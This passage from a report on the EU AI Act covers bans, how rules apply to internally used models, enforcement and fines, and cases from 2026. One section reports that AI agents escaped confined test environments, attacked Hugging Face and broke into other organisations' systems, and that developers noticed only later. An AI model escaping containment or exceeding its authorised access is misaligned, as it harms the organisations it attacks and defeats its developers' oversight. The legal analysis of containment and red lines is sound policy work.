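A ban would make the provider responsible for deciding, before release, whether its system was lawful. Under Article 93, the provider decides whether to release the model, and the Commission can correct that decision later. This is more flexible than a ban because the Commission can accept binding commitments from the provider instead of removing a useful model. But it works only if the Commission learns of the danger in time.

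It also works poorly once a model's parameters are public, since an order to take down the download page does not affect existing copies.

National authorities have separate powers over AI systems. Under Article 79, they can require a risky system to be corrected or withdrawn if it breaches the Act. Under Article 82, they can also act against a risky system that complies with the Act, but only if the Act classifies it as high-risk. If the insurer's general office agent became hard to stop without breaching the Act, neither article would let an authority withdraw it.

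### Models that a developer runs only internally

Loss of control could be most dangerous while a developer is using a new model internally, and the Act is least clear about this stage. It may last months before anyone outside the company can use the model. During that time, the developer might have the model write software, run experiments or help to train its successor, often with more access to the company's computers than any customer would give it to theirs.

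The duties in Chapter V apply to providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. A model that only the company's own researchers use has not been placed on the market, so these duties do not apply to it. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use, but the term applies to AI systems, not models. The exclusion in Article 2(8) for research and testing before release supports the same conclusion, as does the definition of a general-purpose model.

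Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that some obligations can apply to a model that has not been released. Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development. The duty to notify the Commission that a model will cross the compute threshold can arise before training ends. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

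The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a model as being on the market if the company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service, or in a way that affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that decides which European customers' accounts to close would qualify, but one that helps researchers in California design experiments probably would not, even if it were far more capable.

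The Commission's approach fits a model that the company is preparing to sell in Europe, but it is much weaker for one the company never intends to release, because the last sentence of recital 97 cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

In mid-July, an autonomous agent based on two OpenAI models left its confined test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). It soon became clear that many agents had taken part, more than 700 according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The research organisation METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that these agents were part of a group of about 1,200.

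On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. Their agents' targets included European, Australian and American websites.

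These incidents match part of the Code's definition of loss of control. The companies failed to keep their agents within the limits of the tests. They could still shut the agents down, but that ability was no help until they knew there was something to stop. OpenAI says it worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, about a week after it took place.

None of the bans in Article 5 covers these events, since breaking into a computer is not a listed practice.

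Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets of requests. In the first, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. In the second, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and missing summaries of training data. Some press reports merged the two, which made the safety inquiry look larger than it was.

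The Commission then sent the companies questions about the incidents themselves in the autumn, though reports disagree on the date. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says October, while Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on about 9 November that specific questions had been sent the previous Friday. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. She said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

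Bloomberg reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The scientific panel met on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Its 60 independent experts can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

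In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied in the Hugging Face case. Some argue that it does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico agrees that the Act does not cover the test itself, but says that it applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the Union market, as happened in that case.

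The official's position makes practical sense but has little support in the Act's text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and when an agent escapes, no one has supplied it. The best argument for the position is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions from the Act. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data, which describes a planned trial much better than an escape.

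Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could instead show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger for models already on sale in the Union, because the exclusion covers only testing before a model reaches the market. Anadolu Agency named two of the three Anthropic models as Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 and described the third as internal. The Commission could rely on Article 55 for any of them that was on the Union market at the time of the tests, but it would need the official's broader reading for the internal model.

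Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could fine companies only from 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure. A company fined for earlier conduct could also invoke the rule against retroactive penalties. The Commission would be safer basing a fine on what the company did after 2 August, such as leaving the same weakness in its test environment or giving incomplete answers.

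No article of the Act generally requires AI to remain under human control. Virkkunen's statement at the October summit in Dublin that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" fairly describes the Commission's policy. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) takes the quotation from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

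### How lawmakers could add a ban

Article 112(1) requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the list of bans needs changing, and to send its findings to the Parliament and the Council. The Commission cannot add a ban itself, because Article 5 is not among the parts of the Act it can amend by delegated act, a procedure in which the Parliament and the Council can only object. Those parts include the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold.

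A new ban therefore needs ordinary legislation, in which the Commission proposes a text and the Parliament and the Council have to agree on it. This can take less than a year. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the lawmakers adopted it on 8 July 2026 with two bans that were not in the proposal.

A ban on uncontrollable systems would meet more resistance than one on sexual deepfakes because it could affect the main products of the largest AI companies. The Commission also shows little sign of wanting such a ban. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen believes the Union already has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control.

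### Proposals for red lines

Several groups have proposed such limits, mostly as international rules rather than amendments to Article 5. In 2024 scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao agreed in Beijing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposed prohibiting AI systems that can break out of their environment, which is what the agents did two years later.

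The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), organised by the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley, urged governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. One of its examples is a ban on developing any system that people could not immediately shut down after losing meaningful control of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published a month later, calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably.

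**There is no agreed measure of control.** Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed the superintelligence statement as too vague to turn into policy. Control is hard to measure because an agent may obey every command in a test and disobey in a setting the testers did not anticipate. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoid this problem in a 2025 draft treaty by capping training at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Operations are easy to count, but the cap would forbid models that millions of people already use without losing control of them.

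Lawmakers could instead copy the test for image generators in paragraph 1a and prohibit placing a system on the market if unauthorised action is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Some cases would be unclear, as they are under paragraph 1a, but an authority could apply the prohibition to a system that repeatedly escaped from realistic test environments.

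Such a ban would overlap with Article 55, which already requires providers to assess and mitigate the same risk. But it would take effect without an order from the Commission and carry higher fines, and it could bind deployers as well as providers. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports the Commission's view that people can rely on the deepfake ban in court, and they could do the same with this one. However, national authorities enforce Article 5 for many systems while the Commission supervises the models, so the two could disagree about the same product.

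The hardest objection to answer is that a ban could hinder research. To learn how models escape control, researchers have to give them the opportunity to do so. A ban that kept the Act's exclusion for testing would protect this work, but it might not have covered the incidents of 2026, which all began as tests. Removing the exclusion would bring such incidents under the ban, but it might also stop experiments that could prevent future ones.

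A rule on containment would fit these incidents better than a ban on a type of system. The Union already has such a rule for genetically modified microorganisms. Directive 2009/41/EC lets laboratories work with dangerous ones if their precautions match the risk. An equivalent for AI could require developers to isolate test environments, monitor agents while they run and report escapes. Lawmakers would have to make compliance a condition of selling models in Europe to cover tests in California.

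## Who enforces the bans, and what have they done so far?

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the bans against companies that offer a chatbot built on their own model and against AI systems on the largest online platforms. National authorities enforce them against almost everyone else, including most businesses that use somebody else's chatbot. The Act's market surveillance powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, 18 months after the first bans. In its announcements of August and December 2026, the Commission mentions no fine, decision or investigation under Article 5. Its public action against sexual deepfakes has relied on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms.

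### How the Omnibus divided the work

When the European Parliament and Council rewrote Article 75, they made the AI Office solely responsible for two groups of AI systems.

The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, or from another company in the same undertaking, which usually means the same corporate group. Most well-known chatbots belong here. National authorities remain responsible for some systems that would otherwise be in this group:

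- systems related to products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as the lift in the earlier example;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply;
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice.

The second group consists of systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the DSA. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the Union. The group includes these systems regardless of whose model they use, and the exceptions above do not apply to it.

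The AI Office supervises the providers of these systems, but it supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking. National authorities supervise all other deployers. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the bans against the Union's own institutions and agencies, such as Europol.

Lawmakers wanted one body to examine both a chatbot and the model it runs on, since the Commission already had sole power over models. This makes technical sense, because 27 national authorities would struggle to hire enough people who can test a large model, but it makes enforcement against the leading chatbots depend on a single office. The Omnibus promises the AI Office adequate resources "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee any particular sum. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission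 was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

### One chatbot sold in two ways

The Californian company sells its chatbot directly to European customers. It developed both the chatbot and the model, so the AI Office supervises it. The AI Office also handles the case if the company's own recruiters use the chatbot to judge applicants' characters from their private lives, but a French authority handles it if the insurer in Lyon does the same.

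The Polish software house sells a tutoring app built on the same model. Because it is unrelated to the Californian company, a national authority supervises it as the app's provider, while the Commission still supervises the model. The AI Office would take over supervision of the app if the Californian company bought the software house, or if a very large platform built the app into its service.

If the app pressures pupils into buying lessons their families cannot afford, the national authority can order the software house to change it. If the authority suspects that the Californian company supplied, for instance through its API, a system that also breaches Article 5, it must ask the AI Office to investigate. The request must name the company, describe the facts and give sufficient reasons for suspicion. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons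 if it will not.

The division also splits responsibility for a single event between two authorities. When the insurer's agent infers employees' emotions from recorded calls, the French authority investigates the insurer and the AI Office investigates the agent's provider. Neither investigator has all the evidence on its own, because the insurer holds the access settings and the provider holds the test results. Article 75 reduces this problem by requiring national authorities to assist the AI Office, but two bodies must still decide about the same conversation.

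TechCentral.ie calls national authorities the primary enforcers of the new bans on sexual material. They probably are for undressing apps, which small companies often build on somebody else's model, but not for a general chatbot that makes such pictures with its provider's own model.

### What an authority can do

The AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. Under a formal decision, it can also be fined for an incomplete answer. The AI Office can also order the company to give access to the AI system, explain it, and keep relevant data.

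During an inspection, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is necessary. Officials can inspect only premises in the Union, so for a company whose engineers and servers are in California, the order to provide access to the system will matter more than an inspection of its Dublin office.

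A company under investigation can offer commitments to change its behaviour. The AI Office can accept them, make them binding and end the case without finding a breach. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the facts change materially. For example, a provider might commit to stopping its chatbot from inferring emotions in recordings of staff meetings. This could protect employees sooner than years of litigation would, but it would give courts fewer chances to interpret Article 5.

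Before the AI Office finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings. It can then order the company to comply within a set period, restrict the system or withdraw it from the market. Before restricting or withdrawing a system, it must notify the national authority for the market concerned. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, including any penalties. A company can challenge these decisions before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

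National authorities have similar basic powers under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. As a last resort against a serious risk, they can require that access to a website be restricted. If one authority provisionally restricts an AI system for breaching Article 5 and nobody objects within 30 days, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must take appropriate measures too. For other breaches of the Act, the period is three months.

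Corrective orders may matter more than fines. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He argues that having to stop using a system until it complies could disrupt a business more than a single fine. This is one executive's forecast, based on how earlier EU laws developed, but such disruption is plausible for a company whose staff use the same assistant all day.

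### How affected people can complain or sue

Under Article 85, anyone with reason to believe that somebody has breached the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they are not the victim. The AI Office runs an online complaint tool, in all official EU languages, for the systems it supervises. Complainants must identify themselves, describe what happened and name the country. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office handles complaints confidentially and can forward them to a national authority.

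Suppose an employee of the travel company in Porto objects to the voice assistant that flags irritated staff. A complaint about her employer should go to the Portuguese authority, because the employer is an outside deployer. A complaint that the Californian company advertises the assistant for this purpose should go to the AI Office. The forwarding arrangement matters because most employees could not be expected to know which body handles which complaint.

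Article 85 requires authorities to take complaints into account, but it does not guarantee the complainant an investigation or a decision on the merits.

People who work with a provider can use a separate whistleblower tool, which lets them report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Companies that build on another company's general-purpose model have their own channel for complaining about the model's provider.

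The Brussels Times reported the Commission's view that individuals and organisations can enforce the new bans directly in court. Older case law gives this view some support. In *Muñoz* (2002), the Court of Justice held that a trader must be able to sue a competitor to enforce an EU regulation on the quality of grapes. A woman whose picture an app has altered has at least as good a case for relying on a regulation as a grape trader does.

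The Act does not specify what a person harmed by a prohibited practice can claim. Whether they can obtain an injunction, damages or both depends on national law, and they may have a simpler claim under privacy or image rights. The Act's amendment to the Representative Actions Directive has applied since 27 July 2026. It lets qualified consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people, which suits manipulation cases in which each person has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

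### How high the fines can go

A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, Article 101 lets the Commission impose fines of up to €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, but only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In both cases, the percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million.

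Article 99(6) caps Article 5 fines for small and medium-sized enterprises at the lower of the two figures rather than the higher. These firms have fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million.

| Breach | Company with €20 billion turnover | Mid-sized company with €100 million turnover | Small firm with €10 million turnover |
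|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice (Article 5) | €1.4 billion | €35 million | €700,000 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | €600 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| High-risk or transparency duties | €600 million | €3 million | €300,000 |
| Incorrect information to an authority | €200 million | €1 million | €100,000 |

The third column applies to companies that have outgrown the small-firm category but have fewer than 750 employees, which the Omnibus calls small mid-cap enterprises. The lower-figure rule covers them too, except for Article 5 fines. A small firm with a turnover of €50 million therefore risks at most €3.5 million for a banned practice, while a slightly larger company that no longer qualifies as small risks up to €35 million. Article 101 has no lower-figure rule for small firms, but authorities must keep every fine proportionate, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million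 is very unlikely to be fined €15 million.

The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover to make it comply. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, that is about €2.7 million a day.

The new rules for the AI Office also contain a drafting problem over the maximum fine for banned practices. Article 75c(4) lets the Office impose penalties under Article 99(3) to (7), which includes the 7% fine for those practices. The next sentence then applies the 3% ceiling to a breach of "any applicable provision of this Regulation". A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could argue that this includes Article 5, which would reduce its maximum fine by €800 million. The argument should fail, because Article 99(3) sets fines only for breaches of Article 5, so the reference to it would have no effect if the 3% ceiling applied. It would also be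 odd if a national authority could fine a provider more than twice as much as the AI Office could for the same practice.

Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a police force that breaches the ban on live face recognition might pay nothing in one country and a large sum in another. EU institutions and agencies can be fined up to €1.5 million for a banned practice.

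### Enforcement up to December 2026

Enforcement of the bans began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Four months have passed since then, which is a short time to finish a complex case. The Commission has announced no Article 5 cases, but this is stronger evidence about the AI Office than about national authorities, because the AI Office has to publish its decisions, while member states report their fines to the Commission once a year. A small national fine could therefore attract little attention.

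In March 2025, well before any authority could use the new powers, Hungary passed a law that allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Budapest Pride. Civil liberties groups argued that this breached point (h). Attending a banned march is a minor offence, so none of the exceptions for serious crime would cover identifying people there. The ban applies only to real-time identification, so it would not stop police from searching recordings of the march a week later.

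Recital 41 exempts Denmark from point (h), and recital 40 exempts Ireland where it has opted out of the related Union rules on police cooperation.

**Grok.** On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform in the Union. *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that X also faces an investigation under the GDPR.

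The scale of the episode explains the rapid response. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised pictures between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images showed child sexual abuse. Some of the pictures would not breach the new bans, such as those that only showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini.

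The proceedings were still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle asked whether Europe needs more rules on AI or better enforcement of those it has. The case supports her doubts about enforcement, since more than ten months had passed without a decision on material that hardly anyone defends. But while the DSA requires X to manage the risks of its platform, the new bans in points (ba) and (bb) can keep an unsafe image generator off the market even if it has no connection with a large platform.

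X received a DSA fine in December 2025, but for a different matter. The plan it later submitted concerns its advertising database and researchers' access to data, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*.

The Commission cannot fine anyone under points (ba) and (bb) for pictures made in January 2026, because those bans did not exist yet. It could act if Grok has generated prohibited material since 2 December without adequate safeguards. The AI Office would be responsible, because Grok is built into X. It could use evidence from the DSA case only if X agreed, because Recital 32 of the Omnibus requires the company's agreement before authorities use information obtained under one law to enforce the other. Otherwise, the AI Office would have to request the material again.

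On 2 December the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about undressing apps on their services. It asked whether they had assessed the risks, including gender-based violence, and what they did to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The Commission approached the stores because they are often the main way people get these apps, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, a Romanian report of its statement.

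The DSA suits this case better. An app store does not develop the apps it offers, and it is uncertain how far Article 5 covers companies that only distribute a system. Under the DSA, very large platforms must assess and reduce such risks themselves. The requests may lead to investigations and fines, but they do not mean the companies have broken the law, as Noticias RCN's *Sistemas IA que generan o manipulan imágenes sexuales quedan prohibidos* points out.

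### Missing authorities and reachable websites

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. On 2 December 2026, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had none, and eleven other countries had made only provisional appointments, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which cites Politico. Politico had counted six countries without an authority earlier in the autumn, 72news.ru reported. Bulgaria, Hungary and Slovakia were on that list but not the December one, so there has been some progress.

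A country may appoint a regulator before giving it the power to enforce the Act. In Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, a Luxembourg official explains that regulators there cannot enforce the Act until national legislation passes. He names Italy and Denmark as two of the few countries that had already adopted theirs.

These gaps matter most for outside deployers and for apps built on another company's model, because the AI Office cannot take over such cases when a national authority is missing. An authority in another country can act against an app that is also available there, but it is much less clear who would act against an Austrian employer that infers its staff's emotions.

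Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable on the day the ban began, according to research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation that UA.News cites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 181 such sites together averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, as 444 reports.

A count from the first day is weak evidence that the ban will fail. Unless the matter is urgent, authorities normally have to give a company at least ten working days to respond before ordering it to do anything. But the text of the ban had been public since July, and authorities could have identified the largest sites before the first day. The count does show that the operators did not withdraw voluntarily.

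Operators are unlikely to escape the ban by arguing that they placed their systems on the market before 2 December. The Act's transitional rule for older systems expressly leaves Article 5 unaffected, and the ban covers the use of a system as well as its first release. A company that runs an undressing site on its own servers would struggle to argue that it isn't using the system to make the pictures.

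Members of the European Parliament have pressed the Commission on both problems. Sergey Lagodinsky asked for infringement proceedings against the countries that were late, and 81 members called for investigations into AI providers, platforms, app stores and advertising services. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation Witness wants oversight to include payment services too, which could cut off income to operators even if nobody can find them.

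The Commission replied that it had sent high-level political letters urging national governments to meet their obligations. Such letters have no legal force, unlike infringement proceedings, which can end before the Court of Justice but often take years. The requests to Google, Apple and Meta may make the apps harder to find sooner, but anyone who knows a site's address can still visit it.
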